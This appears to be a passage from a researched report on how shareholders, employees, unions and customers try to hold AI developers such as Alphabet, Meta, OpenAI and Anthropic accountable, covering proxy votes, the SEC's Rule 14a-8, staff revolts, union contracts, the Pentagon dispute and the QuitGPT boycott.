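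All of these studies measure outcomes for investors. A company could reward its shareholders while harming everyone else, so the studies cannot show whether founders make safer decisions about AI than ordinary shareholders would. They are more useful for judging how long founders should keep their special votes. If the benefits of founder control fade over time, investors have a reason to want those votes to expire on a set date. Anthropic's founders can keep their special votes for as long as three of them remain.

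## The record of shareholder campaigns

Investors who cannot outvote a founder can still put a resolution on the company's ballot, and the board usually replies. Between December 2025 and June 2026, shareholders of Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft voted on more than a dozen resolutions about AI. All failed, and most got less than 15% of the vote.

### From filing to advisory vote

Investors file these resolutions under Rule 14a-8, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, first adopted in 1942. The process works like this:

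1. An investor sends the company a resolution and a supporting argument, with a limit of 500 words for both. Owning $25,000 of stock for a year is enough to qualify, as is owning $2,000 for three years.
2. The company can try to leave the proposal out. The rule lists the permitted grounds, such as interference in ordinary business.
3. The two sides may negotiate, and the investor may withdraw the proposal in return for a promise.
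4. If the proposal survives, the company prints it in the document that shareholders receive before the annual meeting, usually with the board's reasons for opposing it.
5. Shareholders vote. Most proposals are only requests, so directors can ignore even a majority, although some investors may then vote against them the next year.

A low vote can also end a campaign, because a company can refuse to print a proposal again if the proposal got less than 5% of the vote the first time, less than 15% the second time, or less than 25% any later time.

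Companies that wanted to keep a shareholder proposal off the ballot used to ask the SEC's staff first. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, which recommends to investors how to vote, describes what happened at Amazon when the staff stopped reviewing these requests. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed in five cases, investors withdrew three proposals, and the other four reached the ballot. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Microsoft had already left out a proposal for an independent chair without the staff's approval in 2025 (Grogan-Fenn, 2025).

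### Support for proposals on AI

The table lists the main AI proposals at the four companies. For the two companies where founders hold extra votes, the last column estimates support among other investors. The estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and *Meta AGM Results*, by the blogger Mr. CorpGov. The Meta estimates use the vote counts in the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

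| Company and meeting | Request | In favor | Estimate without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| | Report on climate goals and data centers | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| | Report on control of customer data, including government use | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
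| | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on data used to train AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| | Assess chatbots' effect on data protection | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on climate goals and data centers | 18.4% | |
| | Create an AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% | |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on data centers in countries with poor human rights records | 27.5% | |
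| | Report on preventing customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | 26.3% | |
| | Report on data used to train AI | 13.4% | |
| | Report on AI tools for oil and gas companies | 8.8% | |
| | Report on censorship in generative AI | 0.7% | |

At Alphabet, a proposal on customer data received 744 million of the 12,370 million votes cast, or 6.0%. Insiders' shares, which have ten votes each, carried 8,358 million votes. If all of those went against the proposal, other shareholders cast the remaining 4,012 million, and 18.5% of those were in favor.

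This estimate may be somewhat high. Larry Page and Sergey Brin do not own all the ten-vote shares, and some of the other holders may have abstained or voted yes. Removing only the two founders' votes puts support at about 15%.

With either method, other investors also rejected every AI proposal in the table, so the founders didn't need their extra votes to defeat those proposals. They did need them to defeat proposals to give every share one vote, which an estimated 96% of other investors' votes at Alphabet and 85% at Meta supported.

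Founders' votes make it harder to resubmit a proposal. A company can leave a proposal off the ballot if it has already had two votes and got less than 15% in the latest one. At Alphabet, reaching 15% of the total takes about 46% of the votes that insiders don't hold. The proposal on training data got 12.3% in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026, so Alphabet could leave it off the 2027 ballot even though more than a third of other investors seem to have supported it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that Alphabet can't exclude the proposal, but it applies the 5% threshold to a proposal that has already had two votes. Meta could also exclude its version, which got 9.9% in an earlier vote according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

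Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The latest drop probably came more from changes in which proposals reached the ballot than from investors changing their minds. Support for the training-data proposals hardly changed, and support for Amazon's climate proposal fell only from 20.1% to 18.4%. But Alphabet's ballot no longer included a proposal for a human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising, which had received 14.3% according to PRI, an investor network. Several of the new proposals received almost no support.

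### Alphabet's government customers

The customer-data proposal at Alphabet was the most ambitious attempt so far to question an AI developer about how governments use its technology. Zevin Asset Management, a Boston investment firm, filed it for two clients as Proposal 11. Zevin asked the board to report on risks from gaps in its oversight of data that passes through Google's services and cloud. The report would consider how those gaps could lead Google's products to "facilitate surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" by governments that overstep their powers, and would recommend remedies.

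Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) identified several customers of concern: the Israeli government, which buys cloud and AI services under a contract called Project Nimbus; the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses machine learning to analyze drone and satellite images; and a US immigration enforcement program with access to Google's cloud through a contractor. Alphabet was also expanding in Saudi Arabia.

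In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Investors then had to rely on contract terms and internal reviews that they could not see. Marcela Pinilla, who directs sustainable investing at Zevin, told Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, that investors wanted to know whether Google could see how a government used its tools and whether it would step in if it found misuse.

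More than 40 investors, who together managed $1.15 trillion, joined the campaign. They directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of a company worth $4.4 trillion. Alphabet (2026) recommended that shareholders vote against every outside proposal on the ballot. It said it opposed this one because it already had a multi-layered privacy framework and disclosed a great deal. After that, the investors asked to meet with management. They did not expect to win the vote, but hoped the pressure would lead to a serious review.

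The day before the meeting, Nolan reported that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, would support Proposal 11. NBIM, which manages the fund, also backed the misinformation report and equal voting rights. It opposed the proposals on training data, the audit committee, water and climate goals because it saw no significant gaps in how Alphabet managed or reported those risks. Although the fund was the campaign's biggest ally and wanted more information from Alphabet's board, NBIM supported re-electing all ten directors, including Page and Brin.

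Proposal 11 failed on June 5, and Alphabet had no obligation to publish the report. In late August, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credited only one of the year's ten shareholder proposals, the one about the audit committee, with any effect on the company. Alphabet had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and the board cited it as a reason to vote against that proposal. Alphabet may have had other reasons for creating the committee, which met only once in 2025. Zevin Asset Management complained that the charters of the new committee and the audit committee omitted earlier language about civil and human rights.

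Proposal 11 passed the 5% threshold, so its supporters can file it again if the rule remains in force. The threshold at a second vote would be 15%, about two and a half times the support it received.

### Microsoft and Walmart

Each Microsoft share carries one vote. In December 2025, two human rights proposals received more than a quarter of the vote (Microsoft, 2025). One concerned whether Microsoft's checks could stop customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. Of the two large proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services recommended voting for it, which GeekWire called rare for a first-time filing, and Glass Lewis opposed it. An investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League also opposed it, linking the proposal to the campaign to boycott Israel.

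Before that vote, Microsoft had already cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud services. It did so in September 2025, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them for surveillance of Palestinian civilians. IPJC (2026) points out in a new version of the proposal that Microsoft's earlier reviews had found no evidence of misuse. The investors used the episode as evidence that the company's own checks were not working.

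Microsoft's shareholders are due to vote on the new version on December 8, 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) puts the filers' combined holdings at more than $300 million, up from $80 million a year earlier. One filer, a Catholic congregation, says 56% of non-insider investors supported a similar request at Palantir, a data analytics company. If that is right, non-insider investors will sometimes back a human rights proposal at a technology company, though insiders can still defeat it.

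Workers have also raised concerns about AI at shareholder meetings. In June 2026, Walmart's investors rejected a proposal for a report on how AI affects employees' well-being (Reuters, *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report*, 2026). Ava Williams, who works overnight shifts at a store in Spokane, told the meeting that AI-driven standards were causing injuries and burnout. The founder's family owns more than 40% of Walmart, so a small group can strongly influence such votes even without shares that carry extra votes.

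### Exxon and the evidence on activism

Shareholders have occasionally beaten the management of a very large company. In 2021, Engine No. 1, a new investment fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, ran its own candidates for the company's board. The fund argued that Exxon had earned poor returns on its spending and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and several big pension funds supported some or all of its candidates, and it won three of the twelve seats.

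Exxon's record after the campaign was mixed. Within a year it set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but this excluded the much larger emissions from customers who burn its fuel. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. In 2024 it sued two investor groups to keep a climate proposal off its ballot, and they withdrew the proposal. In 2025 it introduced a program that lets small investors have their shares voted automatically as the board recommends. Exxon's returns improved, but oil prices also rose sharply after the campaign, so the new directors cannot take all the credit.

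Most AI campaigns cannot repeat Engine No. 1's success. Engine No. 1 replaced directors instead of asking them for a report, and it made a financial argument that large investors already partly believed. A similar campaign could work at Microsoft or Amazon. At Meta or Alphabet it would fail even if every investor except the founders supported it, and at Anthropic outside investors could not elect even one director if the founders and the trust opposed them.

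In *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (2015), the economist Caroline Flammer estimated the effect of winning a vote by comparing social and environmental shareholder proposals that narrowly passed at US companies with ones that narrowly failed. She found that adopting such a proposal raised the company's value by about 1.8%, and that labor productivity and sales growth also improved.

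Flammer's study is good evidence that a majority vote can matter even when it is only advisory. But it measures benefits to the company, not to the people the proposal was meant to help. It also applies only to close votes, and a proposal that gets 6% is far from close. Companies may sensibly resist the proposals that would cost them the most.

Shareholders may still gain information from campaigns they lose. In 2021, Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan found that companies disclosed more about their climate risks after shareholders filed environmental proposals, especially when the filers were institutional investors. Such disclosure is closer to what Zevin wanted from Alphabet, although disclosing a risk does not oblige a company to reduce it.

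### Voting or selling

An investor who dislikes what an AI developer is doing could also sell their shares. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), a theoretical paper by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, compares selling with voting when a company harms outsiders. In the model, voting produces the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about other people, while selling does so only if all investors care a lot.

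Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $100 million on safety work that would spare the public $300 million of harm. An investor with $10,000 of its stock would bear $1 of the cost. If her vote decided the matter, she would vote for the spending even if she cared only a little about other people. If she sold her shares instead, someone less concerned would buy them, probably at almost the same price, and the developer would have little reason to change.

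The result reverses if most investors are entirely selfish. Voting then achieves nothing, but the minority who care may raise the company's cost of capital a little by selling their shares.

Founder control weakens the case for voting. If Meta faced the same choice, Mark Zuckerberg would bear about $13 million of the cost, and his vote would decide the matter even if millions of people with a dollar each at stake disagreed. Investors who sold their shares would not hurt him much, unless Meta needed to raise money.

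The AI votes are also a problem for the theory. A report costs each investor almost nothing, yet most investors other than the founders vote against proposals for one. Some may doubt that another report would prevent any harm. Fund managers also cast many of the votes, and a manager who is supposed to maximize clients' returns may not feel free to act on the clients' mild concern for others.

### Campaigns for returns and campaigns for safety

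Some shareholder campaigns about AI are meant to protect investors' returns rather than the public. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, has filed proposals for 2027 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle about whether their AI spending is paying off. It wants Amazon's board to disclose the company's return on its investments in data centers, its own models and AI labs, and how much future revenue the company would need to match its returns over the past ten years. Amazon's capital spending has risen from $4.6 billion in 2015 to about $220 billion in 2026, and over the latest twelve months the company spent $42 billion more than its operations brought in.

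These reports could make an AI developer more cautious or less. If they showed poor returns, investors might demand less spending on new data centers, but they might also demand earlier product releases to recover what companies had already spent. A large vote for such a proposal would be a sign that shareholders want their money back, and it would be a mistake to count it as support for safety.

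Campaigners for safety also tend to make financial arguments, because they have to persuade investors. Zevin Asset Management warned of fines, lawsuits and Iranian threats against Alphabet's property in the Middle East, and NBIM cited its needs "as a financial investor" to explain its vote. This approach can win over funds that would ignore a purely moral appeal, but it works badly when the people harmed have no way to impose financial costs on the company.

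### The proposal to abolish Rule 14a-8

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule that makes companies print shareholders' proposals. SEC (2026) argues that the rule goes beyond the powers Congress gave the commission and intrudes on state law, which governs most relations between a company and its shareholders. It also argues that many of the original justifications for the rule have proved unfounded or weaker than they once were, and that the federal rule may have discouraged states from writing their own.

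The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would let state law and each company's governing documents decide what shareholders could propose. A related change would give companies more freedom to cast shareholders' votes against proposals that were not on the company ballot those shareholders returned, unless they opted out. The SEC also wants to abolish the type of notice Zevin used to publish its case against Alphabet's board.

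Defenders of the rule answer that Congress told the SEC to regulate how companies solicit votes, and that in 1947 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's power to enforce the proposal rule. They add that without the rule, an investor might have to pay to send material to every shareholder. Engine No. 1 spent more than $10 million on its campaign at Exxon, far more than a small investor with $2,000 of stock could afford.

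State law may not fill the gap. In an October 2025 speech, SEC chairman Paul Atkins suggested that Delaware law might give shareholders no right to put advisory proposals to a vote. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies restrict proposals to investors with at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares. The defenders have the better argument about access, because small investors gain little from a right that costs millions to use. The legal question is harder, and courts would probably have to settle it if the SEC went ahead.

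The rescission is still a proposal, and the commission would have to vote again to make it final. The public had 60 days to comment after its official publication. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that files the training-data proposals, has asked companies to promise to keep accepting proposals. Microsoft agreed to do so through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*), but a promise by one company for about a year is a poor substitute for a rule that covers all companies. Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, describes the agreement as a settlement and notes that the group has filed similar requests at Oracle and Procter & Gamble.

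Anthropic's new shareholders have even less time. Someone who bought stock in its November 2026 public offering could not meet the shortest holding period until November 2027, and by then the rule may no longer exist.

### The appeal before Anthropic's share sale

Investors have the most leverage over a developer when it asks them for money, and SOC Investment Group twice tried to use that leverage at Anthropic. In October 2026, it wrote to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, which were helping to sell Anthropic's shares, and urged them to postpone the sale. In a second letter on November 10, it advised prospective investors to be cautious. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* presents these letters as part of the group's work on risks to investors, including weak governance and AI labs' difficulty making an operating profit.

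The other campaign was about danger to the public. On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the center accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organizers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. The signers included computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark, and by November 24 the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

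Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading. They fell below $83 within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune.

None of these movements shows what effect the statement had. The statement came out when the sale was almost complete, and nobody knows what the price would have been without it. Buyers may not have heard of it or may have disagreed with it. They may also have agreed that Anthropic was unsafe and still expected to make money, since most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people who owned no shares.

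### Votes follow wealth

Even if shareholder campaigns fully succeeded, they would not give the public control of AI developers. If Alphabet and Meta adopted one vote per share, voting power would shift from their founders to the other owners in proportion to their holdings. Someone with $10 million of stock would have a thousand times as many votes as someone with $10,000. A person harmed by a chatbot would have no vote unless they owned stock, and the poorer half of American households own so little that they would have almost no say.

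People who save through pension and index funds usually leave the voting to fund managers and may never learn how their fund voted on Proposal 11. Norway's fund publishes its votes and belongs to the whole country, but Norway has fewer than six million people, while Google's products affect billions.

If AI moves income from wages to capital, people who live on wages will have less money to buy shares. Shareholder votes would then become more concentrated, while workers would have more reason to want them.

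## What workers and customers have made AI developers do

Workers and customers can pressure an AI developer without owning shares in it. Developers' own staff have won the largest concessions, though these have not always made the developers more cautious.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017, Google began working on Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone footage. Most employees heard about it only the next year. In April 2018, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

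Engineers who understood machine learning were scarce in 2018, and Google's competitors were eager to hire them. Conceding also cost Google little, because the contract was worth at most about $15 million at first. Internal emails predicted it could grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been a small fraction of Alphabet's 2017 revenue of about $111 billion.

Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. It could do so without asking its staff because it had written the principles itself, whereas a union contract would have bound it until the contract expired. The Pentagon had meanwhile hired other companies for Maven, including Palantir, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than it limited the military.

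A later protest failed. In April 2024, employees occupied Google offices to demand an end to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that is worth about $1.2 billion and shared with Amazon. Google kept the contract and fired about 50 people. Far fewer employees took part than in 2018, much more money was at stake, and Google had cut 12,000 jobs the year before. Any of these could explain the difference in outcome.

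### The revolt at OpenAI

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring him back. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter even though he was one of the directors who had dismissed Altman.

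OpenAI could not have replaced the nine-tenths of its staff who threatened to quit, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so their threat was easy to believe. The board reinstated Altman within days, and he still runs the company three years later.

The employee revolt at OpenAI is the clearest evidence that workers can have great power over an AI developer. But the employees used that power to defeat the board, the only body that could dismiss the chief executive, which made OpenAI's management less accountable to the nonprofit that was supposed to supervise it.

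### Resignations and dissent in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a series of posts, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The posts drew 169 million views within days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

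*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei said that he agreed with most of Coxon's criticism, but the plan he published afterwards was to continue developing AI.

Coxon got a public answer from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which is part of what accountability requires. But he could impose little consequence, because Anthropic lost only one researcher. Amodei's agreement also made the complaint harder to press, since they disagreed less about the danger than about what to do about it.

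*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. Staff also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if this put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither company attributed these steps to pressure from staff. Unreleased models had already caused serious security incidents, which gave executives other reasons to be careful. It is too early to know whether the new caution will last.

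### Whether staff act as workers or as owners

Many employees of AI developers own shares in the company they work for, which could affect their willingness to protest and, at Anthropic, how they vote on directors. Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year and holds $5 million of her company's stock. If a safety delay cut the company's value by 10%, she would lose $500,000, the same as a year's pay.

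OpenAI's staff had a similar interest in November 2023. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. They had reason to want him back both out of loyalty and to protect their own wealth, so it is impossible to tell from the letter which mattered more.

According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Coxon resigned two months before his equity vested, even though he had a financial reason to stay. Unvested shares make it expensive for employees to leave in protest, but once they own shares they can sell, they can afford to quit. Anthropic's stock market listing could therefore make its staff more willing to resign.

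Staff have yet to win a large concession that would clearly have reduced the value of their own shares. The Maven contract was too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. Stopping the training of new models would matter a great deal to investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, and the employees who want it have not organized a mass walkout. Owning shares may be holding them back, but some may also believe they can do more for safety by staying.

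### Whether developers still need their researchers

If AI could do the researchers' work, a walkout like the one OpenAI's staff threatened would no longer put pressure on the company. The best evidence on this comes from METR, which evaluates AI models and spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

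Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimated how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
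2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments that use computing power. If both matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so the work must increase four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase keeps growing and may now be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase. Both figures are very uncertain, and neither reveals on its own whether researchers have gained or lost leverage. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, and AI raises their combined output to that of 1,000 people working without it. By the square root rule, a walkout would slow research on algorithms by these amounts:

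| | Half the researchers leave | All the researchers leave |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 29% | 100% |
| AI makes each researcher ten times as productive | 29% | 100% |
| AI does the work of 900 extra researchers by itself | 3% | 5% |

Researchers keep all their leverage if AI only makes people more productive, and a walkout then harms the company more because it interrupts faster progress. But they lose nearly all that leverage if AI can do the work by itself.

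Anthropic is still closer to the second row than the third. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), by the company's own economists, reached a similar conclusion about its work in general. It found that AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August, and that human attention had become the bottleneck.

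Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that, in sessions with Claude, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. People may simply have been asleep or in meetings for some of that time.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how many people an AI developer needs. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products in May 2026, but The State of AI points out that this figure measures output, not headcount. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that other work can limit the gains from faster coding. If an engineer spends half her time on tasks that AI has not sped up, even instant coding can only double her output.

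Anthropic's hiring suggests that bargaining power is moving from junior to senior staff. Between early 2025 and 2026, junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of staff in technical departments and from 27% to 9% of technical hires. The number of junior staff may not have fallen, because the company was growing, and growth of half in its technical staff would have kept that number the same. But people who hope to enter the industry have less bargaining power.

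Experienced researchers have more leverage. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company was hiring more of them because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Pay also suggests that developers depend heavily on a few people. In June 2025, Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The people with the most leverage are therefore likely to own the most stock.

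Researchers could quickly lose much of their leverage if AI began to do the most important training work alone. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR could question Anthropic only on terms Anthropic accepted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress obtain the full report by subpoena, which would not require Anthropic's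 consent.

### Protection for staff who speak out

Employees know things about a developer that voters, customers and shareholders do not, so they can help others hold it accountable even when they have little leverage themselves. OpenAI once made speaking out risky. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company could cancel the vested shares of former employees who refused to promise never to criticize it. Altman apologized, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

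A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also let staff report these risks anonymously within the company.

The law's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, and the law does not protect reporting a danger by posting on social media. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report something illegal, and building a dangerous model may be legal.

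The European Union's AI Act similarly protects only people who report violations of the act. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect people throughout the United States who report serious dangers from AI, whether or not the developer had broken a law.

### What unions have won

Unions have won limits on AI mostly from companies that use it. The Hollywood strikes of 2023 were the first large test.

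| Workers | Pressure | Terms on AI or automation |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television writers, 2023 | 148-day strike | Studios cannot treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and must disclose any AI-generated material they give them |
| Film and television actors, 2023 | 118-day strike | Studios need consent to make digital replicas of actors, and must pay for using them |
| Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, 2025 | Three-day strike in 2024 and the threat of another | Ports cannot introduce fully automated equipment |
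| Video game performers, 2025 | Strike of almost eleven months | Companies need consent for replicas, and performers can suspend it during a strike |
| Game testers at Microsoft's ZeniMax, 2025 | Vote to authorize a strike | The company must give notice, and bargain if asked, when AI may affect their work |

A union cannot recruit software, so a company could use performers' digital replicas to keep working through a strike. Video game performers can prevent this by suspending their consent to the use of their replicas. But this right does not stop a company from using a synthetic voice that resembles nobody in the union, so it will protect performers less as such voices improve.

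Unions can also enforce these terms through arbitration, without another strike. In November 2025, an arbitrator ruled that the news organization Politico had violated its journalists' contract by introducing AI tools without the required notice and human oversight. But the protection lasts only as long as the contract, and workers may have less leverage each time they renegotiate it.

Most workers who compete with AI have no such contract, and a freelance writer cannot organize a strike against thousands of separate clients. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that AI weakens workers' bargaining power by making once-scarce skills plentiful. It cites research in which job posts for writing and coding fell 21% after ChatGPT appeared.

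These contracts also do little to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI was not a party to the writers' agreement, and the most it could lose was some business from studios. Microsoft is a partial exception because it both sells AI and employs the testers at ZeniMax.

Writers, journalists and researchers might put pressure on developers directly, because models learn from their work. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) explains that they have little leverage individually. Anyone can copy information almost for free, so competition pushes its price toward zero, and a developer barely notices if one author withholds a book. Vincent and colleagues want people who produce information to form organizations that negotiate over payment, reporting and how developers may use models trained on their work. Governments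 would have to make clear that such groups do not break competition law.

Authors have won compensation from an AI developer by suing together. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a class action over its use of pirated books. The settlement compensated authors for past copying but gave them no say over future training. Their leverage was limited because the judge had ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use.

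### Who pays AI developers

Customers' leverage depends on where a developer's money comes from. In 2025, consumers supplied about 70% of OpenAI's revenue, while businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's. Because Google and Meta earned most of their money from advertising, many people used their AI products without paying.

Governments supplied much less revenue. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each over two years. By February 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at about $14 billion a year, so even at its full value, the contract would account for less than 1% of them.

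Small customers have a coordination problem. If a developer earns $1 billion a year from 5 million subscribers who each pay $200, then 500,000 of them would have to cancel to cut its revenue by a tenth. If it earned the same amount from ten companies that each pay $100 million, only one would have to leave. A single subscriber who cancels makes almost no difference, so she may leave it to others to cancel, while the manager of a large account can call an executive and expect an answer.

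Free users have even less leverage. In 2025, only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it. When a free user leaves, OpenAI saves the cost of answering their questions, though it may also lose advertising revenue or a future customer.

Consumers have won at least one quick concession from an AI developer. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users who were attached to the older model complained or threatened to cancel. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The concession concerned a product feature, not the company's conduct toward other people.

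### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a large customer may use its leverage to make a developer less careful. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Anthropic lost its contract and the Pentagon blacklisted it on February 27, 2026.

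Anthropic could afford to lose a contract worth less than 1% of its sales. The blacklisting was a greater threat because companies that sell to the military might also have had to stop using Claude. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government can discourage others from buying. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the blacklisting.

OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to Computing's *Claude tops App Store as Pentagon deal reshapes AI rivalry*, Altman said the deal reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force. These stated limits resembled Anthropic's, but Amodei dismissed OpenAI's account as "safety theater". Competition between developers helped the Pentagon, which would have had more reason to accept Anthropic's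 terms if no other developer had been willing to replace it.

### The ChatGPT boycott

Angry users called for a boycott of ChatGPT under the name QuitGPT. Uninstalls of the app in the United States rose 295% on February 28 from the day before, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% that day and another 5% the next. Claude's downloads rose 37% on February 27 and 51% on February 28, and it became the most downloaded app in the United States.

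The 295% increase in uninstalls means that about four times as many people removed the app on February 28 as on the day before, which could still be a small share of users. If one user in a thousand normally removed it each day, four in a thousand did that day. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* describes 9% as the app's average daily churn, but the 9% is more likely to be the usual day-to-day change in uninstalls, because an app that lost 9% of its users every day would lose 94% of them in a month.

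ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users after the backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon deal, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. OpenAI kept the deal, but within days Altman said the company had rushed the announcement and would add more explicit limits on domestic surveillance to the contract. The boycott probably contributed to this change, but criticism from OpenAI's own staff and the press may have contributed too.

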